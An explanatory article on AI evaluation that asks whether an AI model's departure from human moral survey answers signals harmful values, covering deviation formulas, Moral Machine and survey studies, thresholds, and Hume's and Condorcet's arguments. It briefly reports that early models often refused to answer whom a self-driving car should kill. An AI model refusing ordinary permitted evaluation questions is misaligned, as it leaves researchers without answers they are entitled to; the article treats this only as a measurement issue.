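# Deviation from human moral norms as a sign of harmful AI values

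## What it means to judge an AI's values by their distance from people's

Some evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) ask a system moral questions, compare its answers with those a group of people gave to the same questions, and treat a large difference as a warning about the system's values. The group used as the standard is called the *reference population*. A *deviation score* measures how far the system's answers are from the group's, and evaluators use several different formulas to compute it. Such evaluations rely on an inference from "unusual" to "harmful". Assessing that inference requires understanding what a system's values could be, what counts as a norm, and how departing from a norm can differ from causing harm.

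### How a language model answers a moral question

The systems under test are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text to predict how an incomplete passage continues. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that predicting text well does not make a model safe. Developers therefore add a second stage of training. In a common version, human raters choose between two responses to the same prompt, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

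Evaluators question the finished model in several formats. In some, the model gives ratings. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared a wide range of models with a nationally representative sample of people, using moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment rests on separate concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In other tests, the model must choose between two options, such as the worse of two wrongs, or solve an allocation problem. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) uses allocation problems for which experiments had already recorded people's decisions. In a dilemma, the model reads about a whole situation and gives a verdict. Russo and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, assembled 1,618 real-life dilemmas, each with the spread of people's verdicts and their written reasons.

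Researchers usually score the answers by comparing them with a fixed standard. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers scored the model's verdicts against a reference, which ranged from the judgments of crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) to those of experts. Only 10 papers instead assessed whether a verdict fell within acceptable moral bounds, regardless of what any reference group had said. Artificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem appeared in 37 papers, and real-world cases appeared in 14.

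### Values in a thin sense

None of these tests shows that a model cares about anything. Researchers usually use a model's "values" to mean a pattern in its answers, which *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines as a "latent and stable preference structure". Psychologists use a stricter definition for people. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as guiding principles that hold across situations and differ in importance, whereas a preference is a ranking of particular options. A single test answer is therefore evidence of a preference at most, while the same priority across many situations and phrasings of the question would be evidence of a value.

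Language models' moral choices often don't fit a consistent ranking of values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories about different kinds of wrong and had them pick the worse one. They then checked whether the picks fitted any ranking. If a model treats harming someone as worse than betraying a friend, and betraying a friend as worse than defying a teacher, it should also treat harming someone as worse than defying a teacher. If it picks defying a teacher as worse, its choices fit no ranking. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking on a lenient test, which required at least half of the choices on each pair to follow it. Only 8 passed when the threshold was nine tenths. Swapping the order of the two stories changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons.

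The instability disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged the answers. Four of the five models then showed a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, similar to how most people ranked them in an earlier study. For three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets of answers. Researchers on moral judgment often pool answers, so a model can look close to people on average even when its separate answers follow no consistent order. However, the models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent, and people also reverse their moral choices when the framing or order of the options changes.

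Changing the format can matter as much as changing the order. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) put the same situations to models as ratings, choices and open questions. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response that offered support and financial advice, but chose a different response in all eight head-to-head comparisons and wrote about legal options and safety when asked to answer freely. Overall, the models were more consistent than this. Ratings reliably predicted later choices in 10 of the 17 model configurations with usable data, and the median correlation between the value profile in a model's ratings and the one in its choices was 0.73. Between ratings and free answers, the median correlation was 0.43. "The model's values" therefore refers to dispositions that can be measured in some models and formats, but that a single questionnaire may misdescribe.

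### The average and the ideal

A *statistical norm* is what people in a population judge or do, either mostly or on average. A *prescriptive norm* is a standard for what people ought to judge or do, whether or not most of them meet it. For example, people tell many lies in an ordinary week, but few would say they ought to.

In everyday use, the word "normal" mixes what is average with what is ideal. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked three groups of online participants, 92 people in all, about 20 activities. One group estimated the average amount of each activity, another gave the ideal amount, and the third gave the normal amount. For lies told in a week, the mean answers were 24.25 for the average, 2.75 for the ideal and 8.43 for the normal. For hours of television watched in a day, they were 4.00, 2.34 and 3.03. The "normal" figure fell between the other two for 14 of the 20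 activities, and a statistical model that used both the average and the ideal predicted it better than one that used only the average.

A further experiment tested whether the ideal causes the shift. Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed participants 100 of them in varying lengths, each with a letter grade for how well it worked. Participants asked to produce a normal stagnar were drawn towards both the average length and the length with the best grades. Those asked to produce an average one were not drawn towards the best-graded length, so the effect did not come from misremembering what they had seen. What people consider normal does not always fall between the average and the ideal. For example, participants put the normal delay at a doctor's appointment slightly above the average delay. Bear and Knobe had also picked activities for which they expected the average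 and the ideal to differ.

These results help explain why the step from unusual to bad feels natural. Someone who learns that a model's moral judgments are abnormal may hear a criticism, even though the evaluator only counted answers. This is a conjecture, because the experiments concerned quantities such as hours and lengths, not AI evaluations. Models may also mix the usual with the ideal. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that the answers of language models of that time shifted from what was statistically likely towards an ideal. An evaluator who asks a model what is "normal" may therefore get a mix of a prediction of what people do and a judgment of what they should do.

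Researchers can make the same mistake in more technical language. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that people who score AI systems against human choices often believe they are measuring facts about ethics when they are measuring facts about a society. Someone who denies objective moral facts might reply that social acceptability is the nearest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix concedes this but calls it beside the point, because the fault is in presenting a measurement of opinion as a measurement of something else.

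### Four combinations of deviation and harm

Harm must be defined without reference to what is usual. A *harmful value* is a disposition to rank outcomes or actions in a way that would lead the system to wrong or injure others if it acted on that ranking. Deviation from human norms is a separate property. The wider literature on misaligned AI makes a similar distinction. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points to recent definitions that count unauthorized or deceptive behavior as misalignment whether or not it hurts anyone.

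An evaluator cannot observe a harmful value directly and so measures a *proxy*, something that stands in for it, as a raised temperature stands in for an infection. In these evaluations, the proxy is deviation from human moral norms, and it can be wrong in two ways. In a *false alarm*, the test flags a deviation although the value behind it is not harmful. In a *miss*, the test fails to detect a harmful value because the model's answers look ordinary. The table gives an invented case for each combination of deviation and harmfulness.

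| | Harmless value | Harmful value |
|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | No flag, correctly: like most people, the model ranks physical cruelty as worse than disloyalty. | Miss: the model blames one sex more than the other for the same conduct, and so does the reference population. |
| Unusual answer | False alarm: the model accepts marriage between people of different religions, which most respondents condemn. | Flag, correctly: the model approves of cheating confused elderly customers, which nearly all respondents condemn. |

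The literature discusses cases that illustrate both false alarms and misses. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that a model built to resist prevailing prejudice might be accused of failing to represent human values because it rejects attitudes that many people hold, which would be a false alarm. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) describes several models whose moral judgments put men at a disadvantage, as human judgments also tend to. It offers one possible explanation, which it doesn't claim to confirm, that the models amplify an intuition already in their training data. A model that shared the human bias without amplifying it would have a deviation score near zero on such questions, so the score would miss the bias.

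The deviation score determines which row of the table an answer belongs in, but deciding which column a value belongs in requires a moral judgment that counting respondents can't provide.

### Why evaluators compare models with people anyway

Surveys are attractive partly because they seem to let evaluators look up what people said instead of choosing a moral theory. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether consequences, duties or character matter most. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early system in this spirit, Delphi, whose builders worked from the bottom up by training it on 1.75 million human moral judgments.

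A survey moves the theoretical choices into the design of the test, where they are easier to overlook. Researchers still have to decide whose judgments to collect, and Delphi's came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. They also have to decide how to combine judgments that conflict. Snoswell and colleagues stress that different methods of combining them yield different standards, and that there is no neutral way to choose among the methods. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues more broadly that no benchmark measures whether an AI system is ethical, and that attempts to build one rest on unstated assumptions about how objective ethics is.

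The practical advantages are harder to dispute. Human judgments are easy to reuse. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) takes its picture of human morality from 251,334 judgments about everyday social situations in an existing collection. Models can also answer far more questions than any panel of respondents would. Chetvergov and colleagues sent 27,944 requests to each of 35 model configurations, 978,040 in all.

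### From "human values" to a number

Much research beyond moral surveys also turns values into data. Smart and colleagues started from four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 in which value alignment (the effort to make AI systems act according to human values) was a central topic. Two annotators answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated values as measurable.

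Most of the papers (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% used principles. A typical study showed a rater two responses, recorded which one the rater picked, and treated the picks as information about what humans value. This method discards the rater's reasons and usually the rater's identity, and 91% of the papers named no specific group whose values the system should follow. One exception acknowledged that its method aligned a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly hired labelers and the company's own researchers. Other papers used language models in place of human raters, whom they considered too expensive or too slow. A model's values might then be compared with those of simulated people.

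These percentages describe only part of the field. All four starting papers concern learning from feedback, and three of them concern learning from people's choices between responses, so the papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences. The annotators also agreed more often on whether a paper treated values as measurable (89% of the time) than on whether it defined them (75%). Hegemann and colleagues add that the findings do not cover every approach; the moral benchmark ETHICS, for example, does specify its criteria. The 91% figure matters most for deviation scores, because a distance has to be measured from somewhere, and "human values" gives no starting point unless the evaluator says whose values are meant. Even when an evaluator names the reference population, the score measures only agreement with that population.

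Kirgis found that models differ from the human baseline in the moral foundations they rely on, and that the differences grow as the models become more capable. This could mean that the most capable models have the most dangerous values, or that they have moved away from common opinion for reasons unrelated to harm, or even for good reasons. To judge whether unusual answers are evidence of harmful values, one would have to know how often such values lie behind unusual answers and how often they lie behind ordinary ones.

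## How deviation from human judgments is measured

To compute a deviation score, an evaluator chooses a set of questions, a reference population, a way of asking the model the questions, and a formula for the distance between the model's answers and the population's. Using the score as a warning also requires a threshold above which a model counts as suspect. The same model can get very different scores depending on these choices, and studies that made different choices have reached different conclusions about whether larger models' answers are closer to people's or further from them.

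### Questions, people and prompts

Many evaluators reuse questions that people have already answered. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 15 polls by Pew Research, an American polling organization. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics such as privacy, health and politics, and each poll typically had thousands of respondents. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of respondents who chose each option, using the poll's own weights to correct for over- or under-represented groups.

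The evaluator then needs a comparable set of shares for the model. Santurkar and colleagues gave each option a letter, took the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the next token, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. Many companies don't reveal such probabilities, so evaluators of their models ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Kirgis averaged a model's three most likely ratings, weighted by probability, when the probabilities were available, and averaged ten separate answers when they weren't.

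A model may also decline to answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that in early tests, models frequently refused to say whom a self-driving car should kill. An evaluator can drop refusals, reword the prompt until the model answers, or report refusals separately. Santurkar and colleagues excluded the "refused" option from their distance measure and compared refusal rates separately.

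### Three distance formulas

The simplest formula applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether an action is acceptable. If *h* is the share of people who answer "acceptable" and *m* is the share of the model's answers that do, the deviation on that question is the absolute difference:

d = |m − h|

If 70% of people (*h* = 0.7) and 90% of the model's answers accept the action, the difference *d* is 0.2. The model's deviation score is the average of *d* over all the questions. The values of *h* come from collections that record the spread of people's verdicts, such as the real-life dilemmas of Russo and colleagues.

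Many surveys instead offer a scale of answers, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". If everyone surveyed answered "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but a formula that only checks whether the answers match would score the two models equally. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement along the scale needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Moving all of the answers one step counts as 1, and moving half of them one step counts as 0.5.

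To calculate it, number the options from 1 to N. Let Hₖ be the share of people who chose option k or any option before it, and let Mₖ be the same share for the model. Then:

W = |M₁ − H₁| + |M₂ − H₂| + … + |Mₙ₋₁ − Hₙ₋₁|, where n = N

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so dividing by N − 1 gives a deviation between 0 and 1. In the example, the "fair amount" model scores 1/3 and the "not at all" model scores 1. With only two options, the formula reduces to |m − h|. Santurkar and colleagues subtracted the rescaled distance from 1 and averaged the result over all questions, so a high value in their study means agreement.

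The third formula compares patterns of choice across many dilemmas. It comes from research on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars whose results Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Participants saw scenarios in which a car could not avoid an accident, and chose which of two outcomes should happen. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that the experiment collected 40 million decisions across 233 countries.

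The dilemmas varied in nine respects. The potential victims could be people or pets, women or men, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, and in larger or smaller groups. The dilemmas also varied in whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were obeying the law, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

A participant who spares a young woman crossing legally might do so because she is young, female or obeying the law. Researchers separate these influences with conjoint analysis, a method that varies the attributes at random over many dilemmas. Because each attribute appears alongside many combinations of the others, the influence of the others averages out. Each attribute's *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) is the average change in the probability of being spared when that attribute changes. If people spare the humans in 80% of dilemmas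 that set humans against pets, and the pets in 20%, the effect for species is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Nine such effects make up a preference vector, a list of nine numbers. If m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ are those of the pooled human participants, the deviation is the Euclidean distance, the same formula that gives the straight-line distance between two points:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

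bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, reported the following approximate values for the GPT-4 models of 2023 and early 2024. The models' effect for species was at least 0.9, against 0.6 for people, and the effect for group size was similar. For sparing women over men it was 0.4 against 0.1, for sparing the law-abiding 0.6 against 0.3, and for sparing pedestrians over passengers 0.5 against 0.1. For sparing fit people it was −0.1 against 0.2, meaning that the models slightly favored the unfit. These six differences alone give a distance of about 0.78, near the top of the 0.6 to 0.8 range that the study reports for the GPT-4 family. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distance with 10,000 dilemmas.

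### The average, the distribution and the individual

A model can match people's average answer without giving an answer that any of them gave. Suppose half of the respondents rate an action 0 for wrongness and the other half rate it 4. A model that always answers 2 matches the average exactly, but its Wasserstein distance from the distribution of human answers is 2 out of a possible 4.

A model can also match the distribution of human answers without resembling a person. Suppose that 60% of people call an action acceptable and 40% do not. A model whose answers split 60/40 at random has a deviation of zero, but most people would give the same answer each time they were asked. A person who consistently accepts the action has a deviation of |1 − 0.6| = 0.4, and one who consistently rejects it has a deviation of |0 − 0.6| = 0.6. The average deviation across people is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4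 × 0.6 = 0.48, so a model that scores 0.48 on this question deviates no more than the average person.

The same score means something different when people mostly agree. A question's *consensus level* is the share of respondents who give the majority answer. At a consensus level of 0.95, someone who sides with the majority scores 0.05 and a dissenter scores 0.95. The average person scores 0.095, and a model would have to give the minority answer about half the time to score 0.48.

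| Consensus level | Person with the majority view | Dissenter | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

A test full of contested questions will therefore produce high scores even for ordinary people, so evaluators should score individual people in the same way to learn whether a model is unusual. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, did this with 75 models and 376 people in the United States. Models and people rated how important different qualities are for a well-functioning AI system, and the researchers grouped the qualities into six themes, such as ethics, performance and agency. They compared each model's and each person's ratings with the average human ratings. Of the 75 models, 56 were closer to the human average than the median person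 was. Lau and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are "more human than humans", because the models gave regular, stereotyped answers that resembled the average, while individual people have idiosyncratic views.

The models furthest from people in that study mostly ranked priorities in the same order as people but exaggerated the differences between them. In the lowest-scoring quarter of models, the average correlation with the human pattern was still 0.93. Across all 75 models, the average rating was 9.81 out of 10 for ethics and 1.79 for agency, while people's average ratings were 6.93 and 3.55.

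In the driving dilemmas, bin Ahmad and Takemoto also found that many models chose in the same direction as people but more strongly, and they worry that such models apply moral principles too rigidly. But some of this difference may come from comparing a single respondent with a crowd. A human effect of 0.6 for species could mean that everyone spares the humans 80% of the time, or that 80% of people always spare the humans and 20% always spare the pets. In the second case, a model with an effect of 1 would choose exactly as most individuals do but still be 0.4 away from the pooled figure.

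### What a distance leaves out

Distance measures how far a model's moral judgments are from people's, but not in which direction. If people rate an act of cruelty 3 out of 4 for wrongness, model ratings of 2 and 4 both have a deviation of 1, even though the first is more tolerant of cruelty than the human rating and the second is less tolerant.

The Moral Machine distance also doesn't show the direction of a deviation. According to the human figures in bin Ahmad and Takemoto, the effects for sparing the young, people of high status, the fit and women are about 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that ignored age, status, fitness and sex but matched people in every other respect would have a distance of the square root of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or about 0.62. A model that instead discriminated on these four grounds twice as strongly as people do would have the same distance. The real model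 closest to people in the study had a distance of 0.6.

Evaluators can record whether a model is harsher or more lenient than people by keeping the sign of the difference between their ratings. Kirgis subtracted people's average rating from the model's rating for each question and averaged the results within each moral foundation. A positive average means that the models judged violations of that foundation more harshly than people did. On average, the models were harsher about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The largest gap was for loyalty.

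Signed differences can cancel out, though. A model that is one point too harsh on half of the cruelty questions and one point too lenient on the other half would have an average signed difference of zero. An evaluator therefore needs both the signed and the absolute difference, preferably for each question, to see the size and direction of the disagreements.

### How prompting and sampling change the score

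Even when the questions, population and formula are fixed, the score depends on how the evaluator obtains the model's answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, to four small models in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. He varied whether the model gave only a number or wrote out a justification first (chain-of-thought prompting). He also varied whether the software always picked the most probable token (greedy decoding) or drew at random from the more probable ones (sampling).

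One of Libovický's measures is the mean squared difference between a model's answers and a population's average answers, with every answer rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The United States and the United Kingdom were 0.009 apart, while Germany and Iran, the most distant pair, were 0.069 apart. With chain-of-thought prompting and sampling, the model Mistral was 0.022 from the American average, about as close as some Western countries are to each other. With greedy decoding instead of sampling, it was 0.188 away, much further than the distance between any two of the countries.

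Greedy decoding produces only one sequence of likely tokens, which may not be typical of the answers users receive. Libovický recommends sampling instead, but most of the earlier studies he reviewed used only 1 to 10 samples, which is too few. The squared difference stabilized after about 100 samples, and a measure that compared whole distributions needed several hundred.

Libovický also introduced a measure of whether the model's answers to different questions correlate in the same way as people's. For example, survey respondents who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Comparing one question at a time misses such connections. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across human respondents, then did the same for the model, treating each run of the questionnaire as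 one respondent. The *self-correlation distance* is the overall difference between these two tables of correlations.

The self-correlation distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. Mistral's answers had the lowest average deviation with chain-of-thought prompting and sampling, but their self-correlation distance in that condition was 1.62. Its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's were, so one view in a run predicted the others too well. A low deviation score can therefore hide a difference in how opinions combine. The four models each had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger or newer models may behave differently.

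*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 35 people ranked the same 140 moral statements. Respondents could place only 8 statements in the top group and 8 in the bottom one, so they had to choose between values they might otherwise have rated equally highly. Here too, how closely a model's average ranking matched people's was a poor guide to whether its priorities were organized like theirs.

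Zheng and colleagues also reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1. At the setting with the least randomness, the average rankings from the different wordings had a correlation of only 0.10. Some of this instability was unrelated to wording, since repeated runs with the same prompt had a correlation of only about 0.48. The check also used only three runs per wording. Even so, an evaluator using a single wording could have mistaken an effect of the prompt for a difference in values.

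### Opposite trends with model size

So many choices affect the score that two careful studies can disagree about whether models become more like people as they grow. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger models' judgments in driving dilemmas were closer to people's, while Kirgis found that more capable models' judgments were further away.

The driving study gave 52 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas each. Each model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Larger open models tended to be closer to human judgments, with a correlation of −0.54 between the size rankings and the distance rankings. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while those with 1 billion and 3 billion had distances of 1.2 and 1.5. The size comparison excludes proprietary models because companies rarely publish their parameter counts.

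Size did not fully explain the distances, since the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had distances of 0.8 and 1.6. The study also used a single human average for the whole world, although people's choices in the Moral Machine differed between countries. Since every dilemma offered only two outcomes, the results may not apply to everyday moral decisions.

Kirgis gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of people doing something objectionable, such as a girl laughing at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play, or an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated how wrong each action was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared the ratings with those that American respondents gave in a study published in 2015. For almost all of the companies, the larger and more capable models gave less weight to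 loyalty and authority, and more to care, fairness and liberty.

This evidence is weaker than a correlation across many models. Kirgis read the trend off a chart that compresses the ratings into two dimensions, which omits some of the differences between models. Kirgis classed models as larger or more capable by their place in each company's product line, not by known parameter counts. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because the study used few questions, few models and a single human sample. That sample was about a decade old, so some of the distance could reflect changes in American opinion since then.

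The two findings may both be correct. The studies used different questions, reference populations and ranges of model size. Some of the small models in the driving study made choices that look more like failures to handle the task than like unusual values. For example, the smallest Llama models tended to spare pets over people, and the smaller Gemma 2 models tended to spare the smaller group. Increasing model size could remove such errors and bring models' choices closer to people's. Most of Kirgis's models were well beyond that stage. Their movement away from human judgments could come from how companies train their most capable models, but Kirgis, who raises this possibility, could not test it. Testing whether these differences explain the two findings would require giving both sets of questions to the same models, from very small to very large.

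Lau and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size or release date and how closely it matched human judgments. Of the 75 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, matched people most closely, while GPT-5, from 2025, was near the bottom. Models with names suggesting speed or low cost, such as "mini" or "Flash", were closer on average than those sold as premium or reasoning models, but such names are only a rough guide to size.

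Small models deviate most from human judgments on the driving dilemmas, but large models deviate most on Kirgis's descriptions, so treating deviation as a direct measure of harmful values would lead to opposite conclusions about which models have the worst values. Anyone who claims that models are drifting away from human morality therefore needs to specify which questions and which people they mean.

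### Where to set the threshold

None of these studies sets a score above which a model's values count as dangerous, but comparisons with people can show how large a deviation is. Lau and colleagues used the median person's score as a reference point, and Libovický used distances between countries. An evaluator could flag any model that is further from the average than 95% of respondents are.

That rule would identify unusual models, but it would not be enough to show that they are dangerous. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful values but causes more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that acceptable thresholds differ between uses of the same model. They think that legitimate thresholds should come from suitable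 institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or deliberation that includes the people affected.

### Why the score is not value-neutral

Each step in constructing a deviation score, before the final calculation, involves a value judgment. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot avoid such judgments in designing a test. The final calculation is value-neutral because it only measures how far the model's answers are from the judgments people supplied, and an evaluator might mistakenly defend the whole score as neutral for that reason.

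Choosing the questions means deciding which parts of morality matter. Kirgis's set includes a question about a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, which tests attitudes to sanctity. Someone who thinks that only harm and unfairness are wrong would leave such questions out, and the models' scores would change. Choosing the reference population involves a similar judgment. A sample of Americans and a pool of volunteers from around the world are both defensible, but neither represents all of humanity. The question format also limits the possible answers, since a forced choice between two victims leaves no way to say that a car should not select people by their age or status at all.

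Choosing a distance formula also involves value judgments. The Moral Machine distance gives a disagreement about whether to favor fit people the same weight as an equally large disagreement about whether to save more lives. Any distance that ignores direction treats being kinder than the reference population the same as being crueler by the same amount. Choosing a threshold requires deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one case of harmful values.

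Fixed, published rules are valuable because they let anyone reproduce the score, but choosing the rules still requires judgment. Two evaluators could follow their published rules exactly and still rank the same models in opposite orders because only one included questions about sanctity. Reporting several versions of the score would show how much the result depends on such choices, although someone must still decide which versions to report.

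A deviation score can still usefully describe how a model's answers differ from those of a particular group. Santurkar and colleagues present their measure as a probe and warn developers against optimizing it indiscriminately, since closer agreement with a group could mean matching its racist views. Zheng and colleagues say that their work does not define a "correct" morality. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis that compares models with the World Values Survey, recommends reporting value profiles instead of verdicts on performance. An evaluator who treats a difference as a warning is making a moral claim about it. Weidinger and colleagues recommend identifying and documenting such choices so that evaluators can be held accountable for them.

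## The argument that deviation indicates harm

An evaluator who reads a high deviation score as a warning needs a reason to connect deviation with harm. Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The survey captures what the reference population judges.
2. The population's judgments about harm are mostly right.
3. The model's answers reveal how it would act.
4. Harmful values are commoner among large deviations than among small ones.

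Therefore, a large deviation is evidence that the value behind it is harmful.

"Evidence" here means something that makes a harmful value more probable, so premise 4 would be enough without the others. If harmful values are more common among large deviations, finding a large deviation makes a harmful value more probable, whatever the survey measured. But nobody has a complete list of models' values with the harmful ones marked, so evaluators can't check premise 4 by counting. The other premises give them a reason to believe it. If people are mostly right about harm and a model acts on its answers, a model that rejects people's judgments will tend to do more harm than one that accepts them.

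### From a survey to a model's conduct

A survey can misreport a population because the sample is skewed or because respondents misunderstand a question. The majority's views can also contradict one another even when each respondent is consistent. Snoswell and colleagues raise this last problem, citing work by List and Pettit (2002) on how groups combine judgments.

Suppose a nurse tells a patient a comforting lie, and everyone agrees that the lie was wrong if and only if it harmed the patient and nothing justified the harm. A third of respondents think it did unjustified harm, so they call it wrong. Another third think it did harm but the harm was justified. The rest think it did no harm, although nothing would have justified harm. Separate two-thirds majorities therefore say that the lie was harmful, that nothing justified harm, and that the lie was not wrong. A model that reasons consistently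 must disagree with the majority on at least one of these three questions.

A model's moral answers are also uncertain evidence of how it will act. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a language model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behavior will conform to them. A model's answers can even conflict with each other. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues gave models two moral questionnaires. The models answered each one consistently, but the abstract values they endorsed conflicted with their judgments of concrete violations.

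### Abnormal does not mean harmful

The argument treats deviation as a sign of harm. A stronger claim is that "harmful" means "abnormal", so a value is harmful because most people reject it. If that were true, false alarms and misses would be impossible, since a deviation and a harmful value would be the same thing.

The classic objection comes from David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then, without notice, draw conclusions about what ought to be. He asks for an explanation of this step because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation" (reprinted in Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century interpreters took him to mean that no moral conclusion follows validly from purely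 factual premises. R. M. Hare and others call this thesis "Hume's Law".

Survey results are factual premises. If 90% of respondents condemn an act and a model accepts it, it follows that the model disagrees with 90% of respondents. Concluding that the model's value would lead it to wrong someone requires the further premise that acts most respondents condemn are wrong. That premise is a moral claim, and another survey could not establish it because it would only report more opinions. Whether an act injures someone depends on what happens to that person, not on how many people disapprove.

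Defining a harmful value as one that deviates from human moral norms would make the missing premise true, but few people would accept the consequences. A model that accepts marriage between people of different religions would have a harmful value in a country where most people condemn such marriages, but not in a neighboring country where most people accept them. If opinion in the first country changed, the value would stop being harmful there even if the model and its effects on people stayed the same. The majority could also never be mistaken about which values are harmful, because its own norms would define harm.

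Hume's account of morality does not support the definition, even though he thought that moral distinctions come from feelings of approval and disapproval. He did not count every such feeling as a moral judgment. He thought people make moral judgments from a "common point of view", setting aside their own interests and correcting for their stronger sympathy with those who are near to them or like them. A survey records what respondents say whether or not they have made these corrections. Hume also observed that heroic virtue is as unusual as brutal barbarity, so rarity cannot distinguish virtue from vice.

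The is-ought gap does not defeat the weaker claim that deviation is evidence of harm, because that claim is not derived from facts alone. It rests on an explicit moral premise, that the population's judgments about harm are mostly right. Some interpreters also think Hume's passage rules out only strict proofs of moral conclusions and leaves open whether probable arguments can support them. Either way, defenders of deviation scores still have to show that people's judgments about harm deserve trust.

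### Why a majority might be right

The best reason for trusting human moral norms is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the original version and later revisions. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one correct, and each person has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one. Suppose also that their judgments are independent, so learning that one person is right gives no information about whether another is. If *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

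For 101 people, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of the probabilities that exactly 51, 52 and so on up to 101 of them are right:

P = Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. If each person is right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The judgments behave like tosses of a coin that slightly favors the truth. A single toss is very weak evidence, but over many tosses the share of correct results settles near 55%, which is a majority.

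The same mathematics makes a majority less reliable than its members if each member is slightly worse than chance. If each person is right with probability 0.45, the majority of 101 people is right only about 16% of the time, and surveying more people lowers that further. The theorem therefore can't show that people are good judges of harm, only how much a large group improves on its members if they are.

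The other weakness is that the theorem requires independent judgments, and answering a survey alone, as respondents usually do, does not ensure this. Respondents may have read the same news, grown up with the same religion or misunderstood the same ambiguous wording. Such common causes tend to make their judgments right or wrong together.

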